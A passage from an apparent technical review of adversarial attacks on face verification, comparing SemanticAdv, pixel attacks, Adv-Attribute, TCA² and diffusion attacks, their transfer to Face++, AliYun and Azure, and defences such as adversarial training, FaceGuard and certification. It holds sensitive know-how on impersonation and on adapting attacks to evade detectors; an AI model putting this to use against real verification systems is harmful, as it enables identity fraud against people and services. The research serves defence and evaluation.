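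| Tested on | SemanticAdv, loose/loose | CW, loose/loose | SemanticAdv, strict/loose | CW, strict/loose | SemanticAdv, strict/strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 10.8% | 3.2% | 86.2% | 53.0% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50, cosine | 20.2% | 7.9% | 83.7% | 57.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-101, cosine | 23.6% | 8.0% | 88.8% | 61.7% | 0.0% |

The same attack therefore transfers almost always or almost never, depending on the two thresholds. Suppose the attacker and victim start at a squared distance of 2, and 70% of any reduction in distance carries over to the unseen model. Suppose also that the known and unseen models share the thresholds of the softmax ResNet-101, 1.244 and 0.597.

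| Setting | Distance on the known model | Distance on the unseen model | Limit in the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose/loose | 1.244 | 1.471 | 1.244 | Fails by 0.227 |
| Strict/loose | 0.597 | 1.018 | 1.244 | Passes by 0.226 |
| Strict/strict | 0.597 | 1.018 | 0.597 | Fails by 0.421 |

If the two thresholds are equal, the search stops exactly at the limit the face has to meet, so any loss in transfer to the unseen model makes the face fail. With strict generation and a loose test, the face passes even if only 54% of the reduction carries over. The strict/strict case fails by the widest margin because the attacker loses the same percentage of a larger reduction. Real faces vary in how much carries over, so a few still pass when the expected shortfall is small, as in the loose/loose case.

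The attacker chooses the generation threshold and the operator chooses the test threshold. An attacker who relies on transfer has no reason to stop at the loose threshold, so the rates of 11–24% mostly reflect a poor choice of settings. Against a strict system, the attacker would have to optimize well beyond the strict threshold. Qiu and colleagues tried this only on commercial services. They also give no figures for CW with both thresholds strict, so the two attacks can't be compared at that setting.

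Counting only faces that fooled the known model favors SemanticAdv. At the strict threshold, 76.64% of its edits fooled the softmax ResNet-101, while all of CW's images did. If the test set contained every successful edit, 64–68% of all SemanticAdv edits fooled the known model and also transferred, against 53–62% for CW. But an attacker can discard failed edits before submitting anything, and every person had at least one edit that worked. The higher rates are therefore fair for a single submission, and the failed edits take only computing time.

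Part of SemanticAdv's advantage could also come from making larger changes, because CW penalizes pixel differences from the original image and SemanticAdv does not. The test is also fairly easy, because all four verifiers are residual networks trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The result doesn't depend on the choice of the softmax ResNet-101. With faces made against the softmax ResNet-50, SemanticAdv still led, by 35 to 45 points in the strict/loose setting.

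### Adding the edit without the search

The StarGAN+CW baseline runs CW on an ordinary StarGAN edit, so it should transfer about as well as SemanticAdv if the edit itself caused the better transfer. Qiu and colleagues report the following strict/loose rates for adversarial faces made against the softmax ResNet-101.

| Tested on | CW | StarGAN+CW | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 53.0% | 61.5% | 86.2% |
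| ResNet-50, cosine | 57.9% | 57.0% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-101, cosine | 61.7% | 69.5% | 88.8% |
| Average | 57.5% | 62.7% | 86.2% |

On average, the edit adds 5 points to CW's rate, and replacing the pixel search with the feature-map search adds another 24. The loose/loose results show the same pattern at lower rates, averaging 6.4%, 8.8% and 18.2%.

The 5-point difference may be chance. All six published StarGAN+CW rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests that Qiu and colleagues ran this baseline on 200 faces. Each strict/loose rate would then have a margin of error of about 7 points. The 24-point difference is too large to explain by chance, so most of SemanticAdv's advantage comes from how it searches. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the choice of feature maps from the effect of having no penalty on pixel changes.

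### Face++, AliYun and Azure

Qiu and colleagues submitted faces to Face++ (run by the Chinese company Megvii), Alibaba's AliYun and Microsoft's Azure. They didn't use the services' answers to improve the faces, so success depended on transfer. For Face++ and AliYun, they used the services' thresholds for each false positive rate. Azure gave only a likelihood that two faces belong to the same person, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as a match.

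The table gives success rates in percent. SemanticAdv, CW and StarGAN+CW ran against the softmax ResNet-101 with the strictest generation threshold, a distance of 0.30. MI-FGSM and M-DI²-FGSM could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Qiu and colleagues used the ensemble version of MI-FGSM, which optimizes one image against several models.

| Service and false positive rate | Original photograph | Ordinary StarGAN edit | CW | StarGAN+CW | MI-FGSM | M-DI²-FGSM | SemanticAdv |
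|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++, 1 in 1,000 | 2.04 | 4.21 | 37.24 | 47.45 | 53.89 | 56.12 | 67.69 |
| Face++, 1 in 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 20.41 | 26.02 | 30.57 | 33.67 | 48.21 |
| AliYun, 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 18.00 | 20.00 | 29.50 | 30.00 | 36.50 |
| AliYun, 1 in 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.50 | 8.50 | 17.50 | 18.00 | 19.50 |
| Azure, likelihood 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.09 | 5.56 | 10.82 | 12.04 | 15.63 |

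SemanticAdv has the highest rate in every row, but its lead varies with the baseline. On Face++ at 1 in 1,000, it beats CW by 30 points and M-DI²-FGSM by 12. The comparison with M-DI²-FGSM is more useful because CW was not designed for transfer. StarGAN+CW again falls between CW and SemanticAdv in most rows, and both pixel attacks designed for transfer beat it on all three services.

The generation threshold had a large effect here too. At the 1 in 1,000 test threshold, SemanticAdv's success rate on Face++ was 20.00% when the search stopped at the loose threshold, 58.25% at the strict one and 67.69% at 0.30. On AliYun it rose from 4.00% to 24.00% and then 36.50%. Qiu and colleagues write that SemanticAdv beats CW and StarGAN+CW on every service at every threshold, but their table contains an exception. With loose generation and a strict test on AliYun, SemanticAdv and CW each scored 0.50%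 and StarGAN+CW scored 1.00%, probably a difference of one face.

Face++ accepted 2.04% of the unaltered pairs at a threshold that should accept 0.1%. If there were 196 pairs, that is four false matches instead of the expected 0.2. Face++ was evidently more lenient on these celebrity photographs than at its stated rate, so the attacks on it were easier than they would have been at that rate.

### Whether the leads could be chance

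The published percentages suggest that Qiu and colleagues tested roughly 200 pairs each time. Every AliYun figure is a multiple of 0.5%, which fits 200 pairs. On Face++, 67.69% is 132 out of 195 and 56.12% is 110 out of 196. The Azure figures fit slightly smaller totals. Perhaps Qiu and colleagues submitted 200 pairs each time and the services failed to process a few. The intervals below depend on these inferred counts.

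| Service and false positive rate | SemanticAdv | M-DI²-FGSM | Lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++, 1 in 1,000 | 132 of 195 | 110 of 196 | 11.6 | 2.0 to 21.1 |
| Face++, 1 in 10,000 | 94 of 195 | 66 of 196 | 14.5 | 4.9 to 24.2 |
| AliYun, 1 in 1,000 | 73 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 6.5 | −2.7 to 15.7 |
| AliYun, 1 in 10,000 | 39 of 200 | 36 of 200 | 1.5 | −6.1 to 9.1 |
| Azure, likelihood 0.5 | 30 of 192 | 23 of 191 | 3.6 | −3.3 to 10.5 |

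If the two attacks were equally good, a gap as large as the one on Face++ at 1 in 1,000 would arise by chance about 2% of the time, and one as large as AliYun's about 17%. The Face++ lead is therefore probably real, but the AliYun and Azure leads could easily be chance. This calculation treats the two sets of pairs as independent. Both attacks probably used the same people, which would make the true intervals narrower, but a proper paired test would require the results for each pair.

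Even if SemanticAdv, which had no cap, has a real lead over M-DI²-FGSM with a cap of 8, that lead may not hold if the cap is raised. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) measured how often MI-FGSM made unseen verifiers fail to match a face to its owner. The attack succeeded 3.2% of the time with a cap of 8, 59.6% with a cap of 16 and 96.3% with a cap of 32. The paper tested dodging on other models, so its percentages don't carry over to Face++, but pixel attacks can evidently gain a great deal from a modest increase in the cap.

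The same work suggests another reason for the lead on commercial services. These services normally align and crop the face, which resamples the attacker's pixels. When Parlayıcı and colleagues shifted the sampling grid by half a pixel, MI-FGSM lost up to 55.5 points of dodging success, while an attack of their own with smoother changes lost at most 3.5. SemanticAdv's smoothness penalty may give its changes a similar advantage, but nobody ran the shift test on it.

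All these figures are for the services as they were around 2019 and 2020. The providers can replace their models at any time, so the 67.7% figure does not indicate how Face++ would respond today.

### Adv-Attribute

Three years after the SemanticAdv preprint, *Adv-Attribute* compared SemanticAdv with pixel attacks on IR152, MobileFace and FaceNet, a more varied set of verifiers. Jia and colleagues paired 100 attackers with 10 victims and tested each face on the model they had held back. They set the threshold at a false positive rate of 1 in 100, ten times the highest rate Qiu and colleagues used. The table gives impersonation rates in percent.

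| Attack | IR152, FFHQ | MobileFace, FFHQ | FaceNet, FFHQ | IR152, CelebA-HQ | MobileFace, CelebA-HQ | FaceNet, CelebA-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 19.3 | 21.8 | 2.6 | 26.0 | 29.9 | 3.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 21.0 | 11.9 | 3.4 | 26.8 | 21.7 | 4.6 |
| CW | 16.3 | 16.2 | 2.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 3.3 |
| SemanticAdv | 8.5 | 13.9 | 5.8 | 10.3 | 19.4 | 9.0 |
| Adv-Attribute | 46.3 | 49.9 | 31.9 | 44.3 | 50.2 | 31.8 |

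SemanticAdv did worse than PGD and CW on IR152 and MobileFace but better on FaceNet, where every older attack nearly failed. This contradicts Qiu and colleagues' ranking. Khedr and colleagues also later found that MI-FGSM outperformed SemanticAdv. The stopping threshold may be one cause. SemanticAdv's rates of 8.5–19.4% resemble its loose/loose rates in the original experiments, so Jia and colleagues may have stopped the search as soon as the known models accepted the face. The greater differences between these verifiers could also have reduced transfer.

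Adv-Attribute beats the pixel attacks by at least 17 points in every column, but the pixel attacks may have run below full strength. Jia and colleagues capped the pixel changes at 0.3, which is 77 levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and 38 if they run from −1 to 1. The mean squared errors they report for PGD, MI-FGSM and CW are between 76 and 100, which on the 0–255 scale means a typical change of only 9 or 10 levels. Either the attacks used only a small part of the change the cap allowed, or one of the two figures is on another scale.

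SemanticAdv's image quality also looked poor in this test. Its FID (lower is better) was 138 on FFHQ and 127 on CelebA-HQ, compared with 123 and 113 for CW. Qiu and colleagues' human judges, however, had preferred SemanticAdv's faces to CW's. FID may penalize StarGAN's blur even when a person finds a single face acceptable.

### Attributes requested in words

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Adversarial Face Attack with Text Controlled Attribute*, replace the attribute label with a sentence, such as a request for red lipstick. Their attack, TCA², trains a network to combine the sentence, the attacker's StyleGAN2 latent code and information about the victim into a new latent code, from which StyleGAN2 generates the face. To improve transfer to unseen models, they randomly resize and pad the victim's photograph during training and keep changing which of the known models they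 train the attack against.

They optimized faces on three verifiers and tested on a fourth, again at a nominal 1 in 100. They used 1,000 source images and five victims in each of two datasets, one drawn from CelebA-HQ and the other made up of Korean pop singers. The table's first four columns give percentages for the CelebA-HQ subset, and the last averages all eight results.

| Image submitted | MobileFace | IRSE50 | IR152 | FaceNet | Average, both datasets |
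|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 12.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 59.9 | 70.4 | 39.0 | 34.9 | 49.5 |
| PGD | 50.1 | 61.7 | 45.3 | 38.9 | 46.9 |
| Adv-Attribute | 45.6 | 56.8 | 38.7 | 30.8 | 42.9 |
| Adv-Diffusion | 72.3 | 80.1 | 52.9 | 36.1 | 59.8 |
| TCA² | 73.1 | 78.4 | 53.7 | 42.3 | 61.1 |

MI-FGSM beat Adv-Attribute in six of the eight comparisons and PGD beat it in seven, although Jia and colleagues had reported much higher success rates for Adv-Attribute than for either. Between the two papers, Adv-Attribute's rates on IR152, MobileFace and FaceNet changed little, while the pixel attacks' rates rose sharply, so weak baselines probably explain much of the earlier lead. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned all four verifiers on the datasets they attacked, which may have made the models more alike and helped every attack transfer between them.

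TCA² beat the better pixel attack by 3 to 17 points. Its smallest lead, on FaceNet in the CelebA-HQ subset, is within the sampling error of about 4 points for 1,000 images. The actual uncertainty is larger because those images involve only five victims, and Kakizaki and Yoshida found that success can vary widely between victims. TCA² also uses transfer techniques, while the comparison omits M-DI²-FGSM, the pixel attack that uses random resizing. Part of the lead may therefore come from those techniques rather than from editing attributes.

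*Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-guided Adversarial Inpainting* (2023) gives a third set of figures for Adv-Attribute. On Labeled Faces in the Wild and CelebA, Adv-Attribute scored 84–86% on what appear to be the models used for optimization and 23–32% on the other models. The paper's own attack, which changes only a small patch of the face, transferred better than both Adv-Attribute and SemanticAdv.

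### Diffusion attacks in 2025 and 2026

The newest comparisons leave out SemanticAdv and use diffusion models to produce the edited faces. The largest is in Ahmadieh and Karimian's 2026 paper on Adv-TGD, the attack that trains small adapters for each pair of faces. They averaged impersonation success over four unseen verifiers and two datasets, with five victims in each.

| Attack | How it changes the face | Average success |
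|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.31% |
| TI-DIM | Pixel noise | 41.41% |
| TIP-IM | Pixel noise | 50.04% |
| Adv-Diffusion | Diffusion model | 57.14% |
| TCA² | Text-guided StyleGAN2 | 60.76% |
| P3-Mask | Pixel noise | 69.58% |
| Adv-CPG | Diffusion model | 79.65% |
| DiffAIM | Diffusion model | 82.85% |
| Adv-TGD | Text-guided diffusion model | 85.90% |

The ranking depends heavily on which pixel attack is used for comparison. TCA² beats TI-DIM by 19 points but loses to P3-Mask by 9. The three best diffusion attacks beat P3-Mask by 10 to 16 points. *SIDeR* (2026) reports that its attack, also generative, beats the strongest noise-based attack in its comparison by about 28 points and other generative methods by just over 3.

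We can infer little about editors such as StarGAN from these results. A diffusion attack can refine the jawline, eye shape and skin texture to match the victim, as Ahmadieh and Karimian describe theirs doing, while an attribute editor changes features such as hair colour or eyeglasses.

The newer papers don't update the success rates on commercial services either. Li and colleagues, *SIDeR*, Ahmadieh and Karimian, and *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025), which introduced DiffAIM, all report the services' confidence scores instead. Li and colleagues found a higher mean score for TCA² than for Adv-Diffusion on both Face++ and Aliyun, but readers can't tell from a mean how many faces would pass. If one attack scores 70 on every face and another scores 95 on half and 45 on the rest, both average 70, but at a threshold of 80 only the second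 would succeed, on half the faces.

### Thresholds copied from paper to paper

Most of these later success rates are probably too high. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined 13 published attacks on face recognition and found that ten used the same four thresholds, which first appeared in 2021. The thresholds are meant to give a false positive rate of 1 in 100. They come close on aligned and cropped faces, but many papers resize the whole photograph instead, and then the verifiers accept between 2.3% and 5.4% of unaltered pairs of different people. This inflates the success rates of impersonation attacks. Correcting the threshold cut two published impersonation results by more than half.

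The rates for unaltered photographs in the other papers are consistent with this. Ahmadieh and Karimian report an average of 4.31%, with MobileFace accepting 13.6% of their CelebA-HQ pairs, and Li and colleagues report 12.7% for MobileFace. Jia and colleagues also use the same thresholds for IR152, MobileFace and FaceNet as the DiffAIM paper. The input TCA² received is less certain. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that its attack code uses the whole image, but Li and colleagues write that all their verifiers aligned the faces first.

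A lenient threshold raises the success rates of both pixel attacks and attribute edits, so it does not necessarily change which ranks first. The size of a lead is less reliable than the ranking. Parlayıcı and colleagues point to two published tables of results for the same attack, on the same dataset and at the same nominal thresholds, that differ by up to 23.7 points on one model. TCA²'s lead over the better pixel attack is smaller than that on every verifier.

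Whole-image testing can also understate how well a pixel attack works. TIP-IM, one of the pixel attacks in Ahmadieh and Karimian's comparison, did 25.2 points better at dodging when Parlayıcı and colleagues aligned the faces. When they then included alignment in the optimization, so that the gradients accounted for the resampling, MI-FGSM gained up to 50.2 points on aligned faces. The gains extended to a commercial service. None of the comparisons with attribute editors includes alignment in the pixel attack's optimization.

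## Defences against attribute-edited adversarial faces

A defence can stop a SemanticAdv impersonation by disturbing the optimized mixture of feature maps, without undoing the visible edit. The edit can stay because StarGAN's ordinary eyeglasses almost never make a verifier accept one person as another. Attribute-vector attacks on classifiers are harder to counter this way because the visible edit is the whole attack.

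### Compression, blurring and fewer colour levels

Qiu and colleagues tested SemanticAdv and CW against three defences that alter every photograph before it reaches the verifier. Feature squeezing reduces each colour channel from 8 bits to 4. Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, using a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 1. JPEG compression, at a ratio of 0.75, discards mostly fine detail.

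Feature squeezing leaves 16 levels per channel, 17 apart on the 0–255 scale. If the defender rounds to the nearest level, a change from 100 to 104 disappears because both values become 102, but a change from 110 to 114 grows into a change from 102 to 119. Squeezing therefore scrambles a faint pattern more than it removes it. A large change survives almost intact. If dark spectacles change a skin pixel from 180 to 40, the squeezed values are 187 and 34.

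How much a blur removes depends on how quickly the adversarial change varies across the picture. For a wave running in one direction, this filter leaves the following share of the original height:

| The wave repeats every | Share that remains |
|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 10% |
| 4 pixels | 45% |
| 8 pixels | 84% |
| 16 pixels | 96% |

SemanticAdv's weights lie on a 28-by-28 grid with one position every 4 pixels, so even weights that alternate between neighbours form a pattern that repeats only every 8 pixels. The smoothness penalty favours still more gradual variation. A CW perturbation can alternate from one pixel to the next, so it should be much easier to remove by blurring. This comparison is rough because StarGAN's decoder can produce finer detail than the grid.

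The measured difference between SemanticAdv and CW was small. Qiu and colleagues report the results only in a graph and in words. At a test rate of 1 in 1,000, both attacks kept a high success rate despite the defences, and at 1 in 10,000 SemanticAdv did only "marginally" better than CW. These results weakly support their claim that SemanticAdv is more robust.

The CW attack's success against these defences is more surprising, since the same defences had worked against it on ImageNet classifiers. Qiu and colleagues link the difference to strict generation thresholds, which leave the attacker a margin if the test threshold is looser. But they also write that the evaluation used the same G-FPR and T-FPR. This could mean that the two rates were equal, which would have left the attacker almost no margin, or that both attacks used the same pair of settings.

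Qiu and colleagues don't report how many genuine pairs the verifier rejects after blurring or compression, so the effect on honest users is unknown. They also don't describe an attacker who includes the defence in the optimization. Blurring is a fixed weighted average, so gradients pass through it easily. MI-FGSM performed better when Parlayıcı and colleagues included face alignment in its optimization, which suggests that an attacker could recover much of the effectiveness lost to such a defence.

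### Adversarial training with small pixel changes

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. The defender chooses the network's weights θ to solve

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In adversarial training, the inner search looks for the change δ within the cap ε that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed face. With a cap of 8, the network never trains on a face with any pixel value changed by more than 8. Attribute edits usually change some pixels by much more, so nearly every SemanticAdv face lies outside the training range.

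The network might still recognize such faces correctly, but the loss doesn't train it to. Awasthi, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces*, note that robustness often holds only for the attack used in training. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) cites an earlier finding that adversarial perturbations don't generalize to shifts and rotations, which, like attribute edits, change many pixels by large amounts.

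Qiu and colleagues tested the defence on a network that identifies ten people from CelebA. They started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on MS-Celeb-1M and used 80% of the photographs for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Both the training and test attacks were PGD with a cap of 8, with 7 steps in training and 20 in testing. The table gives the network's accuracy, so higher figures mean a better defence.

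| Training | Unedited faces | PGD | SemanticAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 86.7% | 46.7% | 10% |

These percentages fit a test set of 30 photographs, a plausible size for a tenth of ten people's CelebA pictures. The adversarially trained network would then have correctly identified 26 unedited faces, 14 PGD faces and 3 SemanticAdv faces. The gap between 14 and 3 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 95% intervals are wide, at 28% to 66% for PGD and 2% to 27% for SemanticAdv. The 10% accuracy on SemanticAdv faces is what random guessing among ten names would give.

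The comparison would be unfair even with more photographs, because PGD had a cap of 8 and SemanticAdv had none. An uncapped PGD attack could probably have driven the accuracy to zero as well. The experiment shows that a network trained on small changes can fail on large ones, but it doesn't show that attribute edits are especially hard to withstand. It also didn't test ordinary StarGAN edits. Such edits alone made Kakizaki and Yoshida's classifiers less accurate, so some of the 27 errors may have occurred without any optimization.

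Deb, Liu and Jain (2020) tested dodging on a far larger scale in *FaceGuard*. They attacked ArcFace with six methods, including SemanticAdv, and counted how often it still matched people to their own photographs across about 485,000 genuine pairs. Without a defence, ArcFace matched 99.82% of unaltered pairs, 70.05% under SemanticAdv and an average of 34.27% across the six attacks. After adversarial training, the match rate fell to 96.42% for unaltered pairs and the average under attack fell to 11.23%.

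Deb and colleagues don't report the adversarially trained model's rate under SemanticAdv separately, but it can be at most 67.4%, the sum of six rates that average 11.23%. That is below the undefended model's 70.05%, so adversarial training made this verifier easier to dodge with SemanticAdv. The true rate is probably much lower, because a rate of 67.4% would require the other five attacks to have succeeded every time.

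### Training on edited attributes

A defender can also train on the edits themselves. Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, replace the pixel change with a change of attributes:

min_θ Σ max_{|α̂ − α| ≤ ε} ℓ(f_θ(x_α̂), y)

Here α is the image's attribute vector and x_α̂ is the image that an editor produces for the new vector α̂. In one experiment the editor is AttGAN. The search of Joshi and colleagues would fit naturally into the inner maximization, but Gokhale and colleagues use a different update:

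α̂ ← α̂ − μ∇(ℓ_cls − β · ℓ_const)

ℓ_const = λ₁‖z − ẑ‖² + λ₂‖α − α̂‖²

In these formulas, z and ẑ are the classifier's internal features for the original and the edited image. Each step lowers the classification loss ℓ_cls while pushing the features and attributes away from their original values. The search therefore favours unusual images that the classifier still labels correctly. An attacker wants images the classifier mislabels, so this training may miss the worst cases.

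Gokhale and colleagues tested the AttGAN version on CLEVR-Singles, a set of computer-generated pictures of single objects, where the task is to name the object's colour. After five ordinary passes through the training data, they periodically added edited images, equal in number to 30% of the original set. In the harder test, every training object was in the upper half of the picture and every test object was in the lower half. Accuracy was 59.90% with ordinary training, 65.50% with the better of two pixel-based methods and 69.49% with attribute-guided training. In an easier test with new combinations of size and position, the figures were 89.92%, 94.52% and 95.22%.

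These tests measure how well a classifier handles unfamiliar images when no attacker is searching for its mistakes. Gokhale and colleagues cite the attack by Joshi and colleagues but don't run it, and they don't use faces in any of their experiments.

Faces are also harder to handle than objects whose colour and position are independent, because age and chubbiness help distinguish one person from another. If a verifier is trained on faces with these attributes edited but the identity label unchanged, it learns to ignore useful evidence of identity and may accept more strangers as matches. Gokhale and colleagues had a similar problem when they set β too high, because AttGAN then drew several objects of different colours in one image and the original label no longer fitted. *Robust Training Using Natural Transformation* (2021) avoids such conflicts by editing only attributes that are independent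 of the class. For a gender classifier trained on CelebA, few attributes are likely to be independent of gender.

There is some evidence that training on visible changes reduces accuracy less than training on adversarial pixel patterns. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* reports that training on natural changes avoids the large loss of accuracy on clean images that adversarial training causes. *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness* (2020) tested networks on the same kinds of change they had trained on, and found that training worked better for natural changes than for adversarial ones.

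Ordinary attribute edits are the wrong training data for defending a face verifier, because a verifier that handles all of them correctly could still fail on a SemanticAdv mixture. To train on the mixtures, the defender would have to run a search of hundreds of steps for each face and repeat it as the network changes.

*Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (2023) combines attribute changes and adversarial noise in training. It argues that attribute changes alone cause only a limited loss of accuracy, especially when few attributes are available. That claim fits the results on verifiers but not those of Joshi and colleagues on their gender classifier.

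### Detecting an adversarial face

AMI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) detects adversarial faces by comparing the recognition network with a modified version of it. It identifies "attribute witnesses", the neurons that respond to features people can name, such as eyes or a nose, then strengthens these neurons and weakens the others in the modified version. If the two versions disagree about who a face belongs to, AMI flags the picture. The method assumes that an adversarial change acts mainly through neurons that don't correspond to visible features. An attribute edit may violate this assumption, because it changes visible features too.

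Qiu and colleagues ran AMI on VGG-Face with adversarial faces made against their softmax ResNet-101. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered photographs, it caught 8% of SemanticAdv faces and 12% of CW faces. Random flagging at the same rate would catch 10% of each, so AMI did no better than chance against SemanticAdv and barely better against CW. Because AMI also failed on CW, the test can't show whether it is particularly weak against visible edits.

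The choice of test images raises another doubt. Qiu and colleagues kept the faces whose VGG-Face embeddings differed from that of the original photograph by more than a threshold "defined previously". If that threshold came from the ResNet-101, it has no clear meaning for VGG-Face, whose distances are on a different scale. Some of the selected faces may not have fooled VGG-Face, in which case AMI would have had no conflict to detect in them.

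FaceGuard examines the picture itself. Deb and colleagues train three networks together. A generator adds a varied pattern of changes to each real photograph so that a verifier no longer matches it to the person it shows. A small detector learns to tell the altered photographs from real ones, and a purifier learns to estimate the pattern and subtract it. The training uses no images from existing attacks.

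They tested the detector on 9,164 real photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild and the same number of faces from each of six attacks. Across all six, it missed only 46 faces, 44 from an attack that warps the face and two from AdvFaces. It therefore caught every SemanticAdv face, and its 99.85% accuracy on the SemanticAdv test reflects 28 real photographs, or 0.3%, that it wrongly flagged.

Deb and colleagues also compared older detectors, trained either on three gradient-based pixel attacks or on all six attacks. The table shows their accuracy on the SemanticAdv test, where a detector that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

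| Detector | Trained on pixel attacks only | Trained on all six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional network | 50.21% | 99.92% |
| UAP-D | 50.28% | 76.78% |
| SmartBox | 62.14% | 62.14% |
| Recognition features, MLP | 50.00% | 52.98% |
| Recognition features, LSTM | 50.00% | 55.22% |

A plain network detects SemanticAdv almost perfectly when trained on examples of it, but not at all when trained only on pixel attacks. The two detectors that use the recognition network's own features perform close to chance even when trained on SemanticAdv examples. Deb and colleagues find that these features mainly represent identity and contain little that separates adversarial faces from real ones. AMI also relies on the recognition network's neurons, which may be part of the reason it failed.

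The high detection rates may be due more to StarGAN than to the attack, because StarGAN processed every SemanticAdv face but none of the real photographs in the test. Networks that build a picture by enlarging small feature maps often leave faint regular textures, which a detector can learn. FaceGuard's generator has much the same layout as StarGAN, with two shrinking steps, residual blocks and two enlarging steps, so FaceGuard's detector could have learned similar textures.

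Running the detector on harmless StarGAN edits would show whether it detects adversarial edits specifically or edited photographs in general. If it flags the harmless edits too, it would suit a passport office, which can refuse any edited picture, but not a service whose users often apply filters.

The attacker in these tests didn't adapt to the detector. Deb and colleagues made the faces to evade ArcFace, but an attacker who knew about FaceGuard could add the detector's score to SemanticAdv's loss. One of their ablations suggests that this could work. When they trained the generator to fool the detector directly, the detector's accuracy on AdvFaces was 50%. The detector was still learning, so this isn't a test of the finished system, but it shows how much the result depends on what the generator optimizes.

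The purifier's benefit against SemanticAdv is unclear. It raised ArcFace's average match rate under the six attacks from 34.27% to 77.46% and left the rate on unaltered pairs almost unchanged, at 99.81%. But Deb and colleagues give no separate figure for SemanticAdv, where the undefended rate was already 70.05%. They also find that the purifier reproduces local changes better than slight changes spread over the whole face, which could make it weaker against edits such as pale skin.

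### Certifying a range of edits

Certification aims to prove that no edit in a stated range changes the model's answer. Randomized smoothing does this for small pixel changes, but attribute edits are usually too large for its guarantee, as Kakizaki and Yoshida argued. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) define the range through a generator instead. They encode a face, choose a direction in the code that adds an attribute, and check every picture the decoder produces along that line.

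Their verifier, ApproxLine, follows the line through the decoder and the classifier one layer at a time. A linear layer keeps the line straight, but a ReLU can bend it. For example, the line from (−1, 3) to (1, 1) crosses zero in its first coordinate at (0, 2). After the ReLU, it becomes two pieces, from (0, 3) to (0, 2) and from (0, 2) to (1, 1). Following every piece gives an exact answer, but there can be too many pieces to fit in memory. ApproxLine therefore replaces groups of short pieces with boxes that contain them. Any statement it proves is still true, but it may fail to prove some true statements because the boxes also contain points that the generator never produces.

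Mirman and colleagues applied this to a detector of CelebA's 40 attributes in 64-by-64-pixel images. For one face, they proved that adding a mustache left the detector's answers on 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young", unchanged along the whole line. The answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. It isn't clear that the change on the rest of the line is an error, since a mustache is facial hair. A certificate can't establish whether an answer should stay constant.

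*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the verifier, called GenProve. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) reorganize the generator's latent space so that moving in one direction continuously changes one property, such as whether the eyes are open. Each edit then corresponds to a line segment, which existing verifiers can check without approximating the set of inputs. Their guarantee covers one kind of edit at a time, up to a stated size.

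None of these methods makes a model more robust, and Mirman and colleagues state that ApproxLine is not a defence. An operator could use it to compare models or to find photographs on which a classifier is unreliable. However, the proof applies only to the chosen face, generator and direction, so an attacker with a different editor can produce pictures that the proof does not cover.

The line is also too narrow to cover the stronger attacks. It matches the attribute-space interpolation that Qiu and colleagues tried on face verifiers, where one number moves between two endpoints, but that attack almost never succeeds. Even there, StarGAN's instance normalization would curve the line in ways that ApproxLine's exact steps don't handle. A search over three Fader attributes covers a three-dimensional box, and SemanticAdv's weights cover one with 401,408 dimensions. Less precise methods can propagate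 a box through a network, but the one that Mirman and colleagues tried on their CelebA models couldn't prove anything even for a single line.
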